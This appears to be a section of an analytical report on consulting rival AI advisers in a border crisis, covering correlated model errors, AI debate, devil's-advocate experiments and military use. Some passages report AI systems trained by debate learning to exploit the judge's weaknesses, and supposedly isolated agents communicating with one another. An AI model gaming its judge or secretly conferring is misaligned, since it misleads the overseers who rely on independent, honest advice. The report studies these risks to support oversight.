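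However, a system that makes 37 claims in a few minutes gives its opponent 37 claims to refute, and a judge who counts claims may reward whichever side makes more. Irving and colleagues' procedure deals with this by keeping statements short and following one line of dispute. The limit of 100 words a turn in the October 2026 study is a cruder version of the same safeguard. A leader could also impose a word limit, which would not make the systems more accurate but would give her and her staff time to check their claims.

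Training may make the problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training AI systems through debate improved their answers in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The researchers could see this in mathematics because they knew the right answers.

### Quiz questions and strategic choices

In all these judge experiments, one of the answers was right and the researchers knew which. The border crisis is different, because the neighbour may not yet have decided whether to attack, and its decision may depend on whether the leader mobilises. The best available answer is therefore a probability. If one system must argue that an attack is coming and the other that the troops are exercising, the leader has to work out for herself that the chance is, say, 15 per cent. It would probably be better to have them argue over whether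 the chance is above or below the 10 per cent at which she should mobilise. None of these experiments tested that kind of debate.

The evidence also differs. A debater who quotes a story to a judge can only choose what to quote, whereas an enemy may have planted an intercepted message to mislead. Both systems could then argue honestly from a false record, and neither would have anything to expose, which is the problem of the hidden coin. Still, some parts of a strategic question can be checked. Whether to go to Alaska or Bali has no known answer either, but the debate came down to how fast a passport office works. A good debate about the border might come down to whether field hospitals have arrived, which the leader could send someone to find out.

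It is also much harder to learn whether debates are working for crises than for code. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says. For code, this takes an afternoon. For crises, a government could use past cases with known outcomes, but the systems may have read about them in training, as Carro's AI judges probably had for many of their questions. Forecasts that can be checked within weeks would be a fairer test, though most would concern smaller matters than war.

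Finally, debate helps less with the leader's own part of the decision, which is judging how bad each mistake would be. One system might argue that she should mobilise because losing the border province would be intolerable, and the other that frightening the neighbour into war would be worse. Neither would be lying, so refutation could do little to decide between them, although the more persuasive system could still change her mind.

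## When rival AI advisers share the same errors

A rival adviser can expose a mistake only if it does not make the same one. The value of a second adviser therefore depends on how often both are wrong at the same time and how well the leader chooses between them when they disagree.

### What a second adviser adds

Suppose the question has only two answers, attack or exercise. The primary adviser is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the rival repeats its error with probability r. When it is right, the rival wrongly objects with probability f. The leader follows the advisers when they agree and picks the right side with probability j when they disagree.

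| What happens | How often | Chance that the leader ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Primary right, rival agrees | p(1 − f) | 1 |
| Primary right, rival objects | pf | j |
| Primary wrong, rival objects | (1 − p)(1 − r) | j |
| Primary wrong, rival repeats the error | (1 − p)r | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives her accuracy:

p(1 − f) + j[(1 − p)(1 − r) + pf]

The part in square brackets is how often the advisers disagree. Without a rival her accuracy would be p, so the rival helps only if the whole expression is greater than p. Subtracting p(1 − f) from both sides leaves j[(1 − p)(1 − r) + pf] > pf, and therefore

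j > pf / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + pf]

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements in which the primary adviser is right. The leader therefore has to choose correctly more often than someone who always sides with the primary adviser.

Let p be 0.9 and j be 0.7, which is about how often judges were right after AI debates in one experiment with human judges. If the rival is equally good and its errors are independent, r and f are both 0.1, and her accuracy is 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.18, or 93.6 per cent. Suppose instead that the rival is equally good but repeats six in ten of the primary adviser's errors. In 100 questions it makes six errors that the primary adviser also makes and four of its own, so r is 0.6 and f is 4/90, or about 0.044. Her accuracy is then 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.08, or 91.6 per cent. If the rival's job is always to object, r is 0 and f is 1. The advisers never agree, so she is right only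 when she picks the right side, which is 70 per cent of the time.

| Rival | Advisers disagree | Leader's accuracy | Rival helps if j is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 18 per cent | 93.6 per cent | 0.5 |
| Equally good, shared errors | 8 per cent | 91.6 per cent | 0.5 |
| Assigned always to object | 100 per cent | 70 per cent | 0.9 |

The gain from an equally good rival is (2j − 1)(1 − p)(1 − r), so it shrinks steadily as r rises and disappears when the two always err together. With shared errors, the leader may overrate the advisers' agreement, though the rival is not harmful in itself. When two independent advisers agree, they are wrong about one time in 80, compared with about one time in 15 when they share errors as in the example. If an unexpected attack would be 24 times as bad as a needless mobilisation, she should mobilise at any chance of attack above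 4 per cent. When both advisers call it an exercise, she should therefore keep the army in barracks if they are independent and mobilise if they share errors, assuming they are as reliable when they agree on an exercise as when they agree on an attack.

A sensible leader would do better than the 70 per cent figure for the constant objector, which assumes that she forgets the primary adviser's record and goes by whichever argument impresses her. She would remember that the primary adviser is right nine times out of ten, and treat her impression of the argument as evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The record gives odds of nine to one for the primary adviser. If she thinks the objector has won the argument, the odds fall to 27 to 7, which is still a 79 per cent chance that the primary adviser is right. She should therefore follow the primary adviser whichever argument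 impresses her, and she will be right 90 per cent of the time.

On those terms the objector does no harm, but it helps only if it produces something she would be more than nine times as likely to hear if the primary adviser were wrong than if it were right. A general argument about the neighbour's ambitions will rarely be that strong, but a satellite picture of field hospitals beside the tank columns might be.

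She also may not need to decide which adviser is right. When two equally good advisers disagree, each is right about half the time, so the chance of attack is near one half, far above the 10 per cent at which she should mobilise in the original example. The rival's usefulness then depends on how many of the primary adviser's mistakes it exposes. An independent rival objects to nine in ten of them, and one with shared errors to only four in ten.

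### How often language models err together

An r of 0.6 is close to what researchers have measured in recent systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each pick the better response in 400 pairs. The systems were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if they erred independently and 1 if they always erred together, averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent systems would have.

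If two advisers each err with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that one errs when the other has erred is r = q + ρ(1 − q). With q at 0.1 and ρ at 0.56, r is 0.60. The estimate is rough because each system made only about 30 errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68, which would put the leader's accuracy in the example between 91.2 and 92.1 per cent.

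Errors in the answer key could also make the systems look more alike than they are. If the key were wrong on four questions in 100, and each system really erred on four others, even independent systems would appear to share half their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key changed their measurements little. But they tested this on weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

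*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a different figure of 60 per cent, which is easy to confuse with r. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r is the chance that the rival is wrong when the primary adviser is wrong.

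When a question has only two possible answers, two advisers who are both wrong always agree. If the leader instead asks where along the border an attack would come, they can both be wrong and still disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models systems whose errors are not correlated, and in that case their wrong answers scatter while their right ones coincide. If her advisers were like this, two of them separately naming the same valley would be good evidence that they were right. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

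Adding more advisers does not solve the problem. The majority answer of the 15 models on Colombian law was correct for 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a leader would have had to know which model to believe.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so alike that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The test counted as correct whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, Kohli found a similar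 lack of independence when the models compared pairs of responses.

The measurement closest to what a leader would ask an adviser concerns forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the systems are, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every system. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

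Spiro's more worrying finding is that all three systems overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If they did the same with rare events, which the study does not establish, every system would put the chance of an attack at 12 to 19 per cent when it was really 5 per cent. The leader would mobilise, and consulting another system would confirm her decision. The human forecasters on the site were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. But the forecasters could follow the news while the questions were open, and the models are now old.

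### Whether a different developer or different instructions would help

Studies differ on how much choosing a rival adviser from another company reduces shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading systems from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, all from Google. Kim and colleagues found some benefit. Two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer than otherwise comparable models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other.

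Models sold under different company names may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, gives several reasons not to rely on company names: companies train on overlapping public text, develop new models from the same older ones, and test them against the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors directly, and again whenever a company updates its model. A government that chose two advisers because their errors differed last year might not notice if updates have since made those errors more alike.

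Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of shared training text from other causes of shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek on questions about 300 of the world's writing systems, and found that they erred in the same direction on the same features. The researchers attribute this to the web text from which all four learned. That explanation is plausible, and suggests that even a rival from another country may have the same gaps. But the four systems also have similar designs, and their developers refined them in similar ways, so the study cannot show that the text alone is responsible.

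It is also unclear whether better systems will be more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The paper found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more alike.

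In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, however, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger of their twelve models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. They attribute this to weak models making the same simple errors, which strong models avoid. Programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed. Rival AI advisers may likewise be more prone to shared errors in a crisis, because crises are unusual.

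Giving a model different instructions seems to reduce shared errors even less than using a model from a different developer. Nogueira and colleagues asked each model for an ordinary solution, for one reached by reasoning step by step, and for an unconventional one. The request hardly affected which tests the programs failed. Taking the majority result of five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Human programmers also make the same errors as one another. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers working separately from the same specification often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

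These experiments varied how a system was to answer the question, but none had one system look for faults in another's answer. Finding a flaw can be easier than solving a problem from scratch, so a critic may notice an error that it would have made itself. In the experiments on code and puzzles, critics improved a weaker model's verdicts in three of five pairings. A system's r could therefore be lower when it is told to criticise than when it is told to answer, and a government would have to measure r separately for critics.

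Mixing strong systems with weak ones did reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading systems had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, which were right about 66 per cent of the time. But a weak rival objects wrongly far more often. With a primary adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time and a rival of that kind, r falls to about 0.44 but f rises to about 0.33. The primary adviser is right in 84 per cent of their disagreements, so a leader who picks the right side 70 per cent of the time would be right 85 per cent of the time overall, compared with 90 per cent with no rival. A human staff working without most of the intercepts could be a rival like this, independent but often mistaken. The leader should give its objections less weight than those of an equally strong rival, and look mainly at any new facts that come with them.

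Shared errors can also affect the judge. Goel and colleagues found that AI models marking other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time, but a more accurate model from another family as right only 67 per cent. If the leader has a third AI system choose between two advisers, j may be lowest when she needs it to be high, on questions where the primary adviser and the judge are wrong for the same reason.

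### When both advisers read the same file

All these studies compare systems on self-contained questions, so the shared errors come mostly from what the systems learned or how they reason. But even advisers with nothing else in common can make the same error if both have read the same planted message.

Jury theory makes this limit precise. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Jury theorems*, an overview of such results, finds that this conclusion is false in almost all real applications. Dietrich and List (2004) explain one reason in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors at the same trial are not independent, because their votes all depend on the same evidence. As the jury grows, the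 chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100 per cent.

A small example shows how this interacts with shared training. Suppose the intelligence file on the border is misleading in 6 cases out of 100, and every adviser who reads it is then wrong. Suppose each adviser also misreads 4 of the 94 sound files, so each is still right 90 per cent of the time. If they misread sound files independently, r is about 0.62, much the same as in the case of shared errors above, although the systems share only the file. If their misreadings also have a correlation of 0.56, r rises to about 0.83. With j at 0.7, the leader's accuracy is then 90.7 per cent, less than one percentage point higher than with a single adviser. A government that tested its advisers on benchmark questions would detect only the shared errors that come from training,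 and would expect the rival to help more than it does.

The two causes need different remedies. For shared training, the government can look for a rival whose errors differ on questions with known answers. For a shared file, it needs other evidence, such as a new reconnaissance flight or a source the neighbour does not know about. Team B and the estimators worked from the same secret data in 1976, so their contest could expose differences in interpretation but do little about gaps in what the agencies had collected.

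To find the cause of a shared error, the leader's staff could give the same system the file twice, once without the source they trust least. If its answer changes, the conclusion depends heavily on that source, and a second opinion from a system that has read the same source is worth little.

The leader could also divide the evidence, giving one adviser the intercepts and the other the satellite images. If both conclude that an attack is coming, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had read the same file, because a planted message would have misled only one of them. The drawback is that each adviser knows less. In Israel in 2023, the signs of Hamas's plan were most convincing in combination, and dividing the file would keep such signs apart. The leader could keep some of the benefits of both independent estimates and combined evidence by having each adviser write down an estimate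 from its own part before either reads the whole file.

Consulting rival AI advisers works only if they cannot confer while writing. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. Unless the government can verify that its advisers did not communicate, the leader should treat their agreement as closer to one opinion than to two.

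## AI critics in military and national security staffs

Armed forces have begun to use AI systems to criticise plans as well as write them. It is fairly easy to find out who has bought these tools, but much harder to tell whether their criticism has improved a decision.

### What staffs use and what people propose

The Pentagon is the best-documented user. Its use of commercial language models has spread from managing battles to helping senior officials with scenario planning, courses of action, red-teaming and wargaming, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025). Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such models, as a sign that it is committed to using AI across its operations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that US forces recently used decision-support systems in Iran, and that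 Maven, a Palantir system, reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, on the assumption that they leave the judgment to a human.

Some evidence suggests that the tools broaden planning. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI-assisted wargames in the US armed forces ran faster and explored many more options than traditional ones. But the additional options are not necessarily better, and a commander with an hour to decide may prefer a few good plans to many.

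Other projects are further from use. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) list red-teaming plans and analysts' findings among the tasks that officials and companies have proposed for AI. They also describe REASON, a programme at the US intelligence agencies' research arm that aims to build software to challenge analysts' conclusions. They warn that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. An AI critic's predictions of how a campaign will go therefore have no firmer basis than those of the planner it criticises.

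China's National Defence University has built a "Virtual AI Commander" for exercises. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that officers could submit plans to it for decision or validation. This makes the machine a judge instead of a critic, and an officer who can resubmit a plan until it is approved may learn more about how to get the machine's approval than about war.

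Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who work at the US Army's staff college, propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The system would make leaders consider competing hypotheses and replace phrases like "we feel strongly" with numerical probabilities. Woolley and McConnell believe it would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that demanding a probability of disaster would have made the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger nearly indefensible.

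Nobody has tested the Chief Skeptic, and both examples are weaker than they look. The method of competing hypotheses did not make analysts more accurate in experiments. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. A system that demanded a number might well have received the managers' estimate. Asking for probabilities is still a good habit, because asking both groups would have exposed the disagreement.

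### AI devil's advocates in groups

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes the Carnegie workshop on Taiwan that Hill and Blair cite. Technology and regional experts considered an imaginary Chinese blockade and a hypothetical AI assistant, so the workshop produced informed opinions rather than measurements. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could reduce groupthink by criticizing the preferred strategy and widening the range of options, but could make it worse if people trusted the AI too much to contradict it. One participant compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

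Experiments offer some support for both possibilities. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a prediction from an AI model, and most also had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, which argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view. It either spoke once at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

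Only the version that attacked the AI's prediction and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be nearly one in five if the tests were independent. None of the versions significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the AI when it was wrong. The AI was also right only about 56 per cent of the time on the defendants in the main task, so the groups had more to gain from doubting it than a leader would from doubting a good system.

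The critic knew what the AI had predicted but not how its developers had trained it. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left most defendants of one kind out of the training data, and the AI did worst on that kind. They suggest telling future critics facts like this. A leader could likewise give the rival the primary adviser's test record, including the kinds of question the adviser tends to get wrong.

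Later experiments had an AI system manage the discussion as well as raise objections. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people chose among three job candidates. Each member had some private information, and the group could be sure of the best candidate only by combining it. A GPT-5 facilitator that had not been given the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It spoke only when a second prompt rated an intervention as likely to help. The share of groups that chose the best candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent.

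This is a large effect, but a group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from helping people agree, which is less useful to a leader who decides alone. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the devil's advocate from those of the summaries and prompts.

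A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information but did not significantly improve the final decision, and neither did a human facilitator. The smaller experiment's newer model or devil's advocate might explain the difference, but so might its smaller groups or easier task.

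Israel's warnings in 2023 were similarly scattered, but a facilitator can help only people in the same discussion, and the sergeant and the devil's advocate were not in the same one.

An AI critic might also make it safer for junior people to disagree, though two experiments have not shown this. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus the seniors appeared to control. When a GPT-4o devil's advocate joined in after every eight messages, both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, but juniors did not feel significantly safer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes a similar experiment with 96 people, in which the AI system could also pass on the junior's objections as if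 they were its own. When it did, juniors contributed more but felt less safe, perhaps because the others in a group of four could easily guess whose objections they were.

An AI system, unlike Hubert Humphrey, risks nothing by dissenting. It could therefore raise an objection that no official dares to raise, but the leader could not treat the fact that it objected as a sign that the objection is strong.

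### The border crisis, step by step

Nobody has published a test of rival AI advisers on a question like the border crisis. A procedure modelled on Solarium could work as follows, though someone could bias the result at each step.

A neutral panel first writes the terms of reference. Solarium's terms required Kennan's team to assume that time could favour the West, which was one of the points in dispute. Here the panel should ask for two probabilities, the chance of an attack within two weeks if the leader holds back and the chance if she mobilises, without assuming that the neighbour is rational, bluffing or afraid.

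A leader's decision to mobilise can depend on whether mobilising would itself make an attack more likely. Suppose that a needless mobilisation counts as a loss of 1, an attack on a ready army as 20, and an attack that catches the army in barracks as 29. If the chance of attack is 15 per cent whatever she does, she should mobilise. If it is 15 per cent when she holds back and q when she mobilises, her expected loss is 0.15 × 29 = 4.35 from holding back and (1 − q) + 20q from mobilising. Mobilising is better only if q is below about 17.6 per cent, so a mobilisation that frightened the neighbour enough to raise the chance from 15 to 18 per cent would do more harm than good. A panel drawn only from the defence ministry might not ask whether mobilising could provoke an attack, so the foreign and finance ministries should each name a member.

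Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the agency that owns an AI adviser may gain influence, and that the agencies with the most money, above all the Defense Department, are likely to own the best ones. Disputes with suppliers can also determine whose systems compete. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and was replacing them, while planners were still using them. Having a different ministry buy the rival system would reduce the imbalance of influence between agencies, but not the risk of supplier disputes.

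The two systems should come from different developers, and the government must measure how often both are wrong on the same question. This is hard to do quickly, but according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon test models itself, and keep testing them after purchase, instead of relying on vendors.

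Both systems receive the same file, so whoever selects its contents has great influence, and that may often be an AI system too. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, describes systems that increasingly determine which data count and how commanders see their options. If the primary adviser compiled the file, the rival would lack whatever the adviser left out. Intelligence officers should therefore keep a list of what the file omits, let either system request items on it, and check a random sample of the items neither system requests.

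The wording of the prompt can also change the advice. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a test in which telling a model to "be cautious" or "consider de-escalation" made its output significantly less escalatory. The article treats this as reassuring because users can correct a model that is too aggressive, but an official who writes the prompt can also change the advice without changing the evidence. The panel should write one prompt for both systems, and the leader's staff should run it in a few other wordings. If an estimate moves from 6 to 20 per cent as the wording changes, it is weak evidence about the neighbour.

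Each system answers before seeing the other's answer. It gives its two probabilities, the evidence that matters most, and an observation that would change its estimate. An operator could run a system ten times and pass on the answer he likes best, so the panel should fix the number of runs beforehand and keep every answer.

Suppose system A puts the chance of attack at 6 per cent and system B at 22, and both estimate that mobilising would not change it. The leader's threshold for mobilising is 10 per cent, so her decision depends on which estimate she accepts. Her staff ask each system what it would expect to see before an attack but rarely before an exercise. Both name bridging equipment at the river, which they estimate would be there in eight out of ten preparations for an attack but only one out of ten exercises. She sends a reconnaissance aircraft to look for it.

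| What the aircraft finds | System A's estimate becomes | System B's estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging equipment | 34 per cent | 69 per cent |
| No bridging equipment | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |

Either result puts both systems on the same side of her threshold, so she does not have to decide which is the better adviser. This is the most useful thing cross-examination could do for a leader who knows less than her advisers. The method can fail if the neighbour hides the equipment or displays it as a bluff, or if the two systems share an error about how often it appears in exercises.

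The staff could bias the questioning of the two AI systems by pressing harder on the one whose answer they dislike, which might then change its answer without good reason. They should put the same questions to both and disregard any change in an estimate unless the system gives new evidence or corrects a mistake. They should also hold both systems to a word limit.

Finally, the staff record the forecasts and score them later. A single crisis shows very little about which system forecasts better. If no attack comes, system A will look better, but if B's 22 per cent was right, there was still a 78 per cent chance of no attack. Over 50 separate questions on which A's forecast is 6 per cent and B's is 22, A's forecasts imply about 3 events and B's about 11, a large enough difference to tell them apart. The systems therefore need to make many smaller forecasts in ordinary times, such as whether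 a particular division will be back in barracks by Friday.

The people who choose these questions can favour one system, and so can those who decide whether a skirmish counts as an attack. An office that neither owns nor uses the systems should choose the questions and judge the outcomes. If the leader mobilises, the office should score only the forecasts that assumed she would.

### Time, appearances and reliance on machines

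A government can shorten this process by appointing the panel, buying the systems and writing most of the prompts in peacetime. That leaves the file, the cross-examination and any new reconnaissance for the crisis itself, when time is short. The experts whom Chivvis and Kavanagh convened stopped to question the hypothetical assistant, but they might have needed less time if they had used it before.

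The delay can still do harm, but the leader can estimate how much. Suppose she trusts the two systems equally, puts the chance of attack at 14 per cent, and counts a needless mobilisation as a loss of 1 and a missed attack as a loss of 9. If she mobilises at once, her expected loss is 0.86. If she first waits six hours for the aircraft, the probability of a false alarm is 0.086 and the probability of a missed attack is 0.028, so her expected loss is 0.086 + 9 × 0.028, or about 0.34.

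Waiting also delays the army's readiness by six hours. If an attack could come at any time in the two weeks after the army would have been ready, the delay adds only about 0.02 to her loss. If it could come only on the first of those days, the delay adds about 0.25, and the flight is still worthwhile. If she expected any attack to come within those six hours, waiting would increase her loss overall. So the procedure suits a slow build-up like this one much better than a warning of missiles already in the air.

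Another objection is that the contest could make a decision look well tested when it isn't. The experiments give some grounds for this worry. People in Lee's groups were more satisfied with their decisions after an AI system had argued with them, although the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. A good debate may therefore reassure a leader without telling her much about whether she is right.

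To guard against this, the leader could write down her own estimate and provisional decision before hearing the rival. If dozens of contests never changed an estimate, a plan or a request for information, an inspector could reasonably conclude that they were a formality. Her decision need not change, since Eisenhower seems to have gained from Solarium without changing his mind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logs of this kind for AI systems involved in the use of force, and a named person accountable for each engagement. The logs would be of little use if the leader's own office could edit them.

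Over-reliance on machine advice is harder to prevent. Earlier research by Chiang and others found that groups relied on AI advice more than individuals did, even when it was wrong. Defense One reports that Wharton researchers found people followed a language model's judgment even when they knew it was mistaken. It also reports little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how its AI tools affect their users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in March 2026 that he worried about users depending on a single untrustworthy tool. Buying a second system would address his worry, but staff can depend on two tools as easily as on one. They may even check less because they assume the rival system has already checked, just as some AI judges checked less when a critic was present.

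The staff should therefore make their own estimate before they read either system's, and their superiors should sometimes put known errors into the systems' answers during exercises. If the staff catch only three in ten, the leader will know that their approval of an answer is a weak safeguard. Regular practice might also slow the loss of skill that Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect when people leave the analysis to a machine.

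A probability from a machine may also seem more scientific than it is. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares the appeal of AI planning tools to Robert McNamara's use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and in a later study only 2 per cent of American commanders called them an effective measure of success. Forecasts are easier to check than body counts because an outsider can compare them with what happened. But this helps only if somebody tracks their accuracy and officials do not reward the systems' operators for producing the answers they want.

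### Asking until one agrees

A leader with many AI systems can keep asking until one tells her what she hopes to hear. Leaders could always do this with people, as when Pentagon officials reworked the intelligence on Iraq in 2002, but finding another expert takes time, and the expert may tell others. Asking another AI system takes minutes, and she can also ask the same one again in different words.

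Suppose she starts with a 15 per cent chance of attack and wants to hear that the troops are exercising. Each system is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the build-up is an exercise or an attack, and their errors are independent. If she asks one system, chosen in advance, and it answers "exercise", the chance of attack falls to about 2 per cent. If she instead asks up to ten and stops at the first that answers "exercise", she is almost certain to get that answer when it is true, but she also has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it when an attack is coming. The answer then lowers the chance of attack only to about 10 per cent, right at her threshold. Someone who saw only the last answer would think she had strong grounds for keeping the army in barracks.

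Shared errors would make it harder to find a system that disagrees with the others, so the similarity of current models gives some accidental protection. It protects less against rewording the question, particularly if a system tends to go along with the user. Defense One also describes Princeton research in which ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but no closer to the truth.

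The panel could limit this by naming the systems and the number of questions in advance, and by logging every further query. A leader can always consult another system, and sometimes she should, for example when new evidence arrives or the first two systems both misunderstood the question. But her advisers should see how many systems she asked and what each answered. If nine systems warned of an attack before a tenth gave a reassuring answer, the advisers would then know to give the tenth answer little weight.
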